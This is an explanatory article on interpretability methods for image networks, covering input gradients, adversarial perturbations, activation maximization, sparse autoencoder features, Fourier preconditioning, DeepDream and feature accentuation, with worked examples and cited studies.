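# Probing image networks with adversarial perturbations and feature amplification

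## Why edit an image to study a network

An image network is a program that takes a picture as input and computes numbers from it, usually one score for each label on a fixed list. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's millions of internal numbers, called weights, adjusting them until the scores agree with the labels that people gave to a large collection of photographs. The finished network can be very accurate even when its makers have little idea which properties of a photograph it relies on. One way to find out is to change an image's pixels and record how the network responds. Some edits change the label even though they are too faint for a person to notice. Others build up over many steps into a visible pattern, which gives a clue to what some part of the network detects.

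Ordinary photographs contain many things at once, so finding the ones that produce the strongest response may not show what caused it. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of strongly activating photographs that contain both a cat and a basketball, which leave open whether the network responds to the cat, the ball or the pair. A computed edit can help because it changes only what affects the response. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, bases much of its case for computed images on this ability to separate the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it.

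### From pixels to probabilities

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a network that takes images 224 pixels wide and 224 high, so each image consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listed in order, these numbers form a vector, which is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Every image of this size is a point in the same space, and editing an image moves it to another point. Most points look like television static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, so an edit guided only by the network's response can easily leave that part.

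The network processes the vector in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple function (in GoogLeNet, one that replaces negative values with zero). A unit is one number computed in this way. Most of the work described here uses convolutional networks, in which a layer applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in the image. The units that share a filter make up a channel. GoogLeNet's layer 4a, for instance, has 512 channels, each with a unit at every position in a 14 × 14 grid, or 100,352 units in all. If one of those channels responds to fur, its top-left unit responds to fur in the top left of the image.

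Fur would then be a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described roughly where different kinds of features appear in a network. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to things as complex as whole buildings.

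The final layer computes one score per label, the logit. GoogLeNet has 1,000 of them. A function called softmax then turns the logits S into probabilities P that add up to one:

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), where the sum runs over all labels k.

If a network has only three labels, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If an edit to the image lowers the second logit from 3 to 0 and leaves the others alone, the probability of the first label rises to 97.6%, although its own logit has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because an image can score a high probability for one class just by looking unlike the others.

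### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Backpropagation can show how to change an image to raise the logit for "banana". It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back through the layers, and a single backward pass gives the rate at which the logit changes as each of the image's 150,528 pixel values rises. Nudging the values one at a time would mean rerunning the network for each one. The list of rates is called the gradient with respect to the pixels, or input gradient. Small changes increase the logit if they raise pixel values with positive entries in this list and lower those with negative entries.

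Near the starting image, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues write the score as S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where I is the image, b is a constant and w is the gradient at the starting image. The approximation gets worse as the image moves away, so the usual procedure is to take a small step along the gradient, recompute the gradient at the new image and repeat. The target can be a logit or any other unit or channel, as long as backpropagation can reach the pixels from it.

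Training and image editing both use backpropagation. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, using the gradient of a loss that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. This gradient has one entry per weight, or about 60 million for AlexNet, the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Image editing instead freezes the weights and changes the pixels. Because the network stays the same, the edited image can count as evidence about it.

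### Two kinds of edit

The pattern-building kind came first, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted to know what units deep inside a network compute, and compared this to studying individual neurons in the brain. They froze the weights and searched for the image x, of fixed length ‖x‖ = ρ, that maximizes a chosen unit's value. Without the fixed length, the search could often raise the response just by increasing the contrast. They called this method activation maximization. They started from random pixels, stepped along the gradient, rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the dataset, and repeated both steps until the response stopped growing by much.

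Erhan and colleagues were surprised that most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern on 28 × 28 handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. On 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer converged on a single pattern. They suspected that larger images might be too complicated for a simple picture of a deep unit, though they expected convolutional networks to help.

In December 2013 two papers applied the pixel gradient to much larger networks. Simonyan and colleagues used a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They adjusted an image I to maximize S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the class logit and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the image's squared length. The resulting pictures were understandable but odd, because a single image tended to combine several aspects of the class's appearance. A feature visualization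 is an image made by activation maximization and read as a picture of what the target responds to.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image x and used optimization to look for the smallest change r that would make the network give a wrong label of their choice, while keeping every pixel within its normal range. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the change is known as an adversarial perturbation. They made AlexNet label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Many later methods fix the largest allowed change in advance, as a perturbation budget, and search for the most damaging edit within it.

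Whether such an edit works depends on its direction as well as its size. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that many tiny changes that all push the output the same way add up to a large change.

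The two kinds of edit have much in common, although they look very different. If both target the logit for "ostrich" and start from the same image, they compute the same gradient, which consists of 150,528 numbers. They differ in how they constrain the image after that. An adversarially perturbed image has to stay close to the original photograph, so it still looks like it. Activation maximization can move any distance from the starting image, and its constraint applies to the finished image instead.

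One technical difference remains, and it turns out to be minor. Goodfellow and colleagues differentiate the training cost J, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiate a logit. For a softmax classifier whose cost is −log P(y), with y the correct label, the chain rule gives

∇J = −∇S(y) + Σ P(k) ∇S(k).

So the gradient of the cost is a weighted sum of the logit gradients. Moving the image along it lowers the correct label's logit and raises the other labels' logits, each in proportion to that label's current probability.

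The best evidence that activation maximization is related to adversarial perturbation comes from running it without a constraint. *Feature Visualization* reports that this produces an image full of noise and fine repetitive patterns, to which the network responds strongly but in which a person sees nothing. The article closely links these patterns to adversarial examples, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same artifacts. Mordvintsev and colleagues had this problem when they tried to turn random noise into an image of a banana. They succeeded once they required the image to share some statistics with photographs, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. This kind of requirement is called a natural-image prior.

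A readable picture therefore depends partly on the network and partly on which prior someone chose. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticizes hand-designed constraints because they can introduce biases from outside the network.

### The dumbbell with an arm

*Inceptionism*, a post Google published on 18 June 2015, made these images famous. It showed objects grown from noise, and also photographs altered to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already detected, so that a cloud slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. The second technique, feature amplification, is better known as DeepDream, after the program Google released the following month.

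The post also reports a small finding that is more useful here than the birds. When used to generate images of dumbbells, one network produced them with a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. It seemed to have learned the arm as part of the object. The post suggests that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

If they were right, this is a fault that ordinary testing misses. A network that relies partly on arms will score well as long as the test photographs also show people lifting the weights. It will fail later, on an arm with no dumbbell or a dumbbell lying on a shelf. The picture pointed to the problem before anyone had to collect such photographs. But the post offers the explanation only as a "maybe", and reports no count of arms in the training photographs and no trial with arms alone.

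Eight years later, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) ran something close to that trial in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They looked for features that accompany an object in training photographs and are enough to trigger its label when the object is missing. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they gathered 75 real photographs in which two people agreed that the object was absent but at least two of four classifiers still assigned its label. The supplement lists dumbbell among the 100 classes, with "athlete" as the accompanying feature, so some networks do assign the label "dumbbell" to photographs of athletes without dumbbells.

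This supports the suspicion but doesn't settle it. The four classifiers were not Google's 2015 network, and the collection includes only photographs that classifiers got wrong, so it shows that the error happens but not how often. It also doesn't support the post's guess about the training data, which was probably stronger than necessary. A network can learn to associate a class with an object that is missing from most of that class's training examples. In the same study, bird feeders were enough to trigger "hummingbird", although a feeder was visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

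### Two questions to ask of any such image

Researchers now make these images for networks with more serious uses than recognizing everyday objects. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) uses images that maximize a class logit to study networks that classify tissue samples, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which generate pictures.

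An optimized image may not show how the network responds to ordinary photographs, because the search for the strongest response covers the whole space of images and may end far from any photograph. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the method to a model of brain responses, warns that its optimized images go beyond anything found in natural data and may reflect adversarial quirks of the model. An image is faithful if it matches how the network behaves on ordinary inputs, and we can't establish that by looking at the image alone. Checking the dumbbell image, for example, required photographs of athletes.

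The person looking at the pattern may also misread it, and the strength of the response is a poor guide to whether they have. When the TRIBE v2 study repeated its search for a region associated with faces, the image with the highest response was not clearly the most face-like. The study recommends choosing representative images by eye, which is reasonable but could let people choose the picture they hoped to see.

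*Feature Visualization* gives an example of a natural interpretation that turned out to be wrong. The optimized image for one unit in GoogLeNet showed two eyes above downward-curving edges, so a viewer could reasonably have concluded that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then presents several more images for the same unit, optimized to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly fit this pattern, and one of those that activated the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

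## Choosing which part of the network to probe

The dog-fur images came from increasing the response of one small part of GoogLeNet. The part chosen as the target determines what the resulting image is evidence about. Below, A[i, j, c] is the value of the unit at row i and column j in channel c of a chosen layer, and S(k) is the logit for label k.

| Target | Quantity to increase | Question it answers |
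| --- | --- | --- |
| Single unit | A[i, j, c] | What does the network detect at this one place? |
| Channel | Σ A[i, j, c] over all positions | What does this filter respond to, wherever it appears? |
| Whole layer | Σ A[i, j, c]² over all positions and channels | What does this layer already detect in this image? |
| Direction | Σ v(c) A[i, j, c] over all positions and channels | What does this mixture of channels respond to? |
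| Class logit | S(k) | What counts as evidence for this label? |
| Class probability | exp S(k) / Σ exp S(m) over all labels m | What makes this label beat the others? |

A single unit in a convolutional network depends on only part of the image. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so amplifying the unit produces a pattern in one spot. Amplifying a channel increases the sum of its units at every position, so the pattern can appear anywhere and often repeats. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images.

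The layer target sums squared activations, ΣA², so its gradient, 2ΣA∇A, weights each unit's gradient by the unit's current value. A unit at 10 therefore affects the image ten times as much as a unit at 1 with a gradient of the same size. This strengthens whatever the layer already detects, which is the effect DeepDream relies on.

For a direction, v is a list of weights, one per channel. A channel is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions can also be added together. *Feature Visualization* combined a target for black-and-white images with one for mosaics and produced a black-and-white mosaic.

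### Logit or probability

As the three-label example showed, an edit can raise a label's probability just by lowering a rival's logit. For a label c, the rates are

∂P(c)/∂S(c) = P(c)(1 − P(c)) and ∂P(c)/∂S(k) = −P(c)P(k) for a rival k.

With the earlier logits of 5, 3 and 1, a small increase in the first logit raises the first label's probability at a rate of 0.115, and a small decrease in the second raises it at a rate of 0.102. So if we optimize an image to raise the probability of "cat", much of the increase may come from making the image less like a fox.

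This is the standard explanation for why logits tend to give better-looking images, as they did in *Feature Visualization*. The article's alternative explanation is that softmax just makes the optimization harder. One possible reason, based on the formulas, is that both rates contain the factor P(c), which makes the gradient tiny if an image of noise starts with a probability of 0.001 for the chosen label.

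A known remedy for tiny gradients is to maximize the log probability, log P(c) = S(c) − log Σ exp S(m). This removes the small factor from the gradient but still rewards lowering the scores of other classes. *Feature Visualization* found it no better than maximizing the raw probability, which is some evidence that tiny gradients are not the problem. But this was an informal impression, and the article does not settle the cause. It also says that probabilities become a reasonable target when a strong generative model keeps the image realistic.

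### Cats, foxes and cars

A channel can respond to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. The dog-fur images shared a texture, but channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer 4e, which *Feature Visualization* labels "mixed4e, unit 55", produced more varied results. Its images, optimized to differ from one another, showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Someone who made only one image of this channel might see a cat and miss that it also responds to cars.

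If single channels are sometimes the wrong targets, directions might be better, but there is no particular reason to expect most directions to be meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions about as meaningful as individual units, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found individual units interpretable more often than random directions. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues reported experience that fell between these findings. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than single channels. They hand-picked their examples of random directions and admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose good ones.

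### Three features in two units

Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic units. It is the storage of more features than there are units, so that features have to share. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a layer's activations x are a sum of feature directions,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where m is much larger than the number of units and most of the amounts a are zero for any one input.

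A layer with only two units, whose values can be negative, can represent cats, cars and grass using three directions 120 degrees apart, such as (0.87, 0.5) for cat, (−0.87, 0.5) for car and (0, −1) for grass. The reading for a feature is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by the matching entry of the feature's direction, with a negative total replaced by zero.

| Photograph contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Grass reading |
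| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 is polysemantic. Cats and cars raise its activation equally, and it is highest when both are present, so activation maximization on unit 2 would tend to produce a mixture of cat and car. A cat alone scores 1 on the cat direction and a cat with a car scores 0.5, so maximizing that direction instead favours a cat by itself.

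In the last two rows, features that appear together interfere with one another, and when all three are present, the readings vanish. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together. Some researchers suspect that this interference also contributes to adversarial examples.

### Learning the directions

In a real network nobody knows the feature directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to learn them from one layer's activations. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list of feature values z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x by adding up one learned direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. A common version minimizes

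‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|z(k)|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the feature values.

In the two-unit example, the activations for a cat, (0.87, 0.5), can come from feature values of (1, 0, 0) or (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Both lists rebuild the activations perfectly, but the values add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first list, where only the cat feature is active. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values.

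Most recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into square patches and carry a list of numbers for each patch from layer to layer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with ten times as many features as numbers per patch and at most 38 features active at once. They then used individual features as targets for activation maximization, in which the gradient runs from the feature's activation, z(k), back through the encoder and the frozen vision network to the pixels. Afterward, they tested whether people could interpret the features.

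### How good are the learned features?

The best case for these features as cleaner targets comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), by Pach and colleagues. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and scored each unit and feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, as judged by a separate image network. About 90% of the autoencoder's features scored better than the original units even when it had no more features than the layer had units, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more features. In a user study, people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time.

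But in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that this score barely distinguished trained autoencoders from an untrained one with random weights or from random activations. They acknowledge that the score was not designed to be averaged over all features, as they did, but a good average still can't show that training found anything.

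Klotz and colleagues also built a stricter test. They matched features to things people had labelled in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, then used an image generator to change just one of those things. If a feature represents a spotted breast, it should switch on when a plain breast becomes spotted. Trained autoencoders responded in the right direction, while untrained ones scored close to zero. This is better evidence that training finds something real, because the test depends on a controlled change to the image.

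The same study found that, on the bird photographs, the features matched people's labels much less closely than linear probes did. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with those labels on the same activations, so the activations contained information that the autoencoder had not isolated. Longer feature lists didn't reliably help. In one design, the match with the bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend lists of moderate size.

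An autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well even when most of its directions don't match the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

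They then trained deliberately restricted autoencoders on language models. In one kind, every direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The best restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. On a test of editing the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal training.

They have much less evidence on images. They compared trained and random autoencoders at four layers of CLIP by looking at the photographs that activated each feature. Some trained features looked clearer in layers 3 and 9, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They report no scores for this comparison. The claim that vision autoencoders fail to beat simple baselines is therefore less well supported than the claim about language models, and the results with edited bird photographs are evidence against it.

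Different measures of quality also disagree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders that explained 89–99% of the variation in the activations of three vision transformers. They then had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches and use the description to predict the feature's activity on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the setup, and did not track Pach and colleagues' score.

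The captions may explain part of this poor result because they lose visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues point out. Two of their three designs were also not very sparse, with about 50% and 20% of features active, so they are a weak test of what sparsity can do.

Features may also not reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) retrained autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds and paired up the most similar directions. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. They interpret this to mean that roughly half the features reappeared, but every feature changing partially could produce the same average.

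Their proposed fix requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Separate runs that used it agreed much more closely, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that these runs had all started from identical directions. When they gave the runs different starts on a language model's activations, the fix no longer helped. The runs ended about 0.35 apart in cosine distance, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary autoencoder.

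*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) treats autoencoder features as candidates because they may be unstable, split or mixed, which seems right. They are worth trying as targets, but an image doesn't necessarily show a single concept just because its target is a sparse autoencoder feature.

### Matching the target to the question

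The class logit is a good starting point for finding out what a network associates with a label, as with the dumbbell and the arm. The difference S(fox) − S(cat) is better for finding out why the network prefers "fox" to "cat". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the search suppresses only "cat". The full probability is better when all the competing classes matter.

For a question about the network's interior, a channel is the easiest place to start because it requires no extra training. If one description covers several different images made for the channel, as "fur" did, the channel may be good enough. A single unit is better if position matters, for instance when checking whether a detector behaves differently near the edge of the image. The whole-layer target is good for exploring a photograph, but it mixes too many features to support a claim about any one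 of them.

If a channel's images have nothing in common, a direction is worth trying. Someone who knows which concept they are looking for and has labelled examples should probably train a linear probe and use its weights as v. The bird results suggest that this direction will track the concept better than an autoencoder feature. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Training it at least twice from different random starts shows which features recur, and those are preferable.

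Photographs that strongly activate a feature are a useful check on the optimized image. In vision transformers, however, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports features that are not tied to one place in the image, and looking at the most activating photographs or patches may fail for these features.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder also covers only one layer. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trace how earlier layers contribute to a later one using a related network, which rebuilds part of each layer's output from sparse features of that layer and the ones before it. In CLIP, keeping the contributions of only four of the twelve layers recovered the original model's accuracy.

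## Amplifying a feature, starting from noise or a photograph

Whether the target is a channel, a direction or a logit, the same short loop produces the image:

1. Start with an image x, which can be random noise or a photograph.
2. Run x through the frozen network and read off the target's value, f(x).
3. Backpropagate from the target to the pixels to get the gradient, g = ∇f(x).
4. Replace x with x + ηg, where η sets the step size, and clip any pixel value that leaves the valid range.
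5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of steps or when the response stops rising.

The size of g can differ a lot between targets, so a step size that works for one may be useless for another. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook that Google published with the original DeepDream, solves this by dividing the gradient by its average absolute value. Each step then changes the pixel values by an average of 1.5 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) added an operation after step 4, such as a slight blur, to tidy the image before the next pass.

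### Why the plain loop produces noise

Without any such help, the loop produces the noisy images described earlier, and *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. If the loop runs long enough, some of what the target really detects also appears, but the noise dominates.

Checkerboard patterns in the gradient come partly from the way networks shrink images. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the image. A filter three pixels wide covers pixels 1–3 of a row, then 3–5, then 5–7, so pixels 3 and 5 count twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 count once. If every weight is 1 and the target is the sum of the outputs, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others nearby, whatever the picture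 shows. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the patterns to this uneven overlap.

Choosing a filter size that avoids overlap isn't enough to prevent a repeating pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 × 2 filter and a stride of 2, so each pixel counts exactly once. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, and the gradient repeats this pattern, with −1 at one pixel in every block of four. Some convolutions in ResNets, a common family of image networks, are a more extreme case. They have a 1 × 1 filter and a stride of 2, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the input positions receive any gradient through such a layer.

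Many networks also shrink images by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the position that held that value. This position varies from window to window, which is probably why some of the noise is less regular than a checkerboard. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured the gradients in a ResNet50 and found more high-frequency content with max pooling than with average pooling, though average pooling left some too.

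Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network's weights are another cause. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges had an average of 5.4. To use both, the next layer may need much larger weights on the fine-edge filters. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would exaggerate fine detail. They call this explanation tentative, and *Feature Visualization* also says that nobody fully understands the noise. If they are right, a network with better-designed strides and pooling would still produce some of the noise.

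### Moving the image between steps

The network's grid normally stays in the same place relative to the image, so each step adds the checkerboard to the same pixels and the pattern builds up. Shifting the image by a random amount before each step, known as jitter, disrupts this buildup. In the row example, a one-pixel shift turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 1, 2, and the two average to 1.5 everywhere. Odena and colleagues show DeepDream images made with and without jitter, and the artifacts are severe in those made without it.

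*Feature Visualization* combines jitter with other random changes, an approach it calls transformation robustness. At each step, the recipe makes these changes in order:

| Change | Setting | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pad | 16 pixels | Keeps edge artifacts out of the picture |
| Jitter | Up to 16 pixels | Moves the image relative to the network's grid |
| Scale | 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | Changes the spacing of fine patterns |
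| Rotate | A whole number of degrees from −5 to 5 | Turns fine patterns out of line with the grid |
| Jitter again | Up to 8 pixels | Moves the image once more |
| Crop | Removes the padding | Restores the frame |

The gradient then flows back through these changes to the original image. Over many steps, the loop increases the average of f(τ(x)) instead of f(x) alone, where τ is a random combination of changes.

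Small changes are enough because the noise is so fine. Scaling by 1.05 moves a point 20 pixels from the centre by one pixel, and rotating by 5 degrees does the same to a point about 11 pixels from the centre. In a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, that shift swaps light and dark. An eye 40 pixels wide looks almost the same afterwards, so the steps that build the eye reinforce one another while the steps that build the noise mostly cancel. However, the resulting picture would be misleading for a channel that does depend on detail this fine.

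### Building the image from waves

The other main part of the recipe changes what the loop adjusts. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow ones that make broad light and dark areas to fast ones that make fine detail. The loop can adjust the strengths of these waves and compute the pixels from them:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z is the list of numbers being adjusted, w gives each wave a fixed weight, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels.

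In photographs, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. The weights follow this pattern, so the entries of z for a typical photograph are about equally large at every frequency. The same change in z therefore changes a slow wave much more than a fast one.

Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and uses a matrix factorization, the Cholesky decomposition, to find three uncorrelated colour coordinates. In these coordinates, brightening a region takes a smaller step than giving it an unusual tint.

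The article's images were optimized for 2,560 steps using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is a standard optimizer that divides each variable's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's recent size, so early in the run each entry of z moves by about 0.05 per step, regardless of its gradient's size. A wave with a tenth of another's weight therefore changes about a tenth as much.

### Preconditioning and distance

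The gradient is usually described as the direction of steepest ascent, where the target rises fastest per unit of distance moved. Which direction this is depends on how one measures distance. The ordinary measure adds up the squared changes to each pixel, so a faint checkerboard and a slight overall brightening can count as equally far from the original.

A two-pixel image shows how the choice of distance measure matters. Suppose the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. With the ordinary measure, the best small step brightens the first pixel three times as much as it darkens the second, which mainly increases the contrast between them. Now suppose a change in contrast counts as three times as far as an equal change in shared brightness. The best step then brightens both pixels, in the proportions 1.22 and 0.78. It still raises the target (3 × 1.22 − 0.78 is positive),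 but the result is much smoother.

Replacing the gradient in this way is called preconditioning. With plain gradient steps, the gradient for an entry of z is, by the chain rule, w times the gradient for its wave, and converting the step back to the image multiplies it by w again. A wave with a weight of 0.1 therefore moves by 0.01 times its gradient. With Adam, the factor is closer to 0.1, as above. If distance instead means the largest change to any one pixel, the steepest direction changes every pixel by the same amount, and *Feature Visualization* finds that this increases high frequencies.

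Preconditioning doesn't move the target's peaks, but it changes how quickly the search moves in each direction and can change which peak it climbs. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the better images come only from speed. Ordinary ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it might eventually produce equally good images. But preconditioning seems to reduce noise even without the other remedies, so it may also lead the search to different peaks. The article reports much better results with preconditioning, but notes that differences in settings make a fair comparison hard.

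A stricter version removes the fast waves altogether. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* builds images 256 pixels wide from a 64 × 64 grid of waves, so the finest detail can't form. In a separate test, starting the search at 64 pixels and moving up to 128 and then 256, instead of starting at full size, raised the response of the brain region associated with faces from 3.59 to 13.33 times the average of the other regions. Colour made the images worse but barely changed the score, which was 0.343 for a colour version and 0.339 for a grey one. The colour image had a pink and teal overlay of fine texture, which the paper describes as adversarial.

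Recent studies combine different visualization techniques. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses Fourier waves to visualize sparse autoencoder features, with a penalty that encourages dark backgrounds. *SALVE* (2025) adjusts the pixels directly and relies on random transformations and penalties for large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbours. Comparisons between the two studies' images would have to account for these differences, since a dark background in the first, for example, may just result from the penalty.

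### DeepDream

DeepDream runs the same loop from a photograph. Google's notebook maximizes the sum of squared activations over a whole layer, which creates feedback because units that are already more active get a stronger push. Suppose a cloud gives a bird unit a value of 2 and a building unit a value of 1. If each grows in proportion to its current value, they might reach 20 and 10. The gap grows from 1 to 10, and where the two patterns require different changes to the same pixels, the bird pattern will tend to dominate.

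TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial instead increases the average activation, without squaring, in two layers of a later network, InceptionV3. Every active unit in a layer then has the same weight, so the feedback is weaker. This version is easier to run today because Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023, but its different objective means the pictures show something slightly different about the network.

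The notebook processes the photograph at several sizes, called octaves. For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, it starts with a copy about 373 pixels wide and takes ten steps. It then subtracts the small photograph to isolate the added pattern, enlarges that pattern by a factor of 1.4, adds it to a larger copy of the photograph and takes ten more steps. Two more rounds bring the image to full size. A filter that responds to a patch 100 pixels wide covers more than a quarter of the smallest copy's width but only a tenth of the largest's, so the early rounds create large shapes and the later ones fill in detail. According to TensorFlow, using a single size makes all the patterns about the same scale.

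The chosen layer largely determines how complex the patterns are, and the photograph affects where they appear and what they become. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, that rocks and trees turned into buildings, and that birds and insects appeared among leaves.

The training data also affects which features appear. Miller's *DeepDream*, an article adapted from a book on art made with computers, describes Mordvintsev's first such image, from May 2015. It started as a cat and became a "nightmare beast" with extra eyes and dog-like features across its body. Miller attributes this to the network having been trained on more dogs than cats, because ImageNet includes 118 breeds of dog. A snout in a DeepDream image is therefore poor evidence that the photograph contained anything like a dog. An easy check is to run the program on several unrelated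 photographs, because a pattern that appears in all the results probably has little to do with any one photograph.

Repeated zooming eventually removes the photograph's influence. The notebook runs DeepDream, enlarges the middle of the result by about 5%, and uses that as the next starting image. After 14 rounds, the frame covers about half the width of the original photograph. After 100, it covers 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the width, or about six of the original 1,024 pixels, and everything visible has come from the network. Some patterns keep returning, and the notebook compares them to basins of attraction, regions from which a search always ends at the same point. These sequences can suggest which patterns the network produces most readily, but they are no longer evidence about the photograph.

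### Feature accentuation

DeepDream is a blunt way to find out why a network responded to one particular photograph, because it changes the whole image. Keeping the pixels close to the original goes too far the other way and tends to produce an adversarial perturbation that nobody can see. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) looks for something in between. It starts from a photograph x₀ and maximizes

f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

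where h gives the activations of an early layer, τ is a random crop with added noise, and λ sets how strongly the image must resemble the original. Both images get the same crop at each step, so the penalty always compares matching parts.

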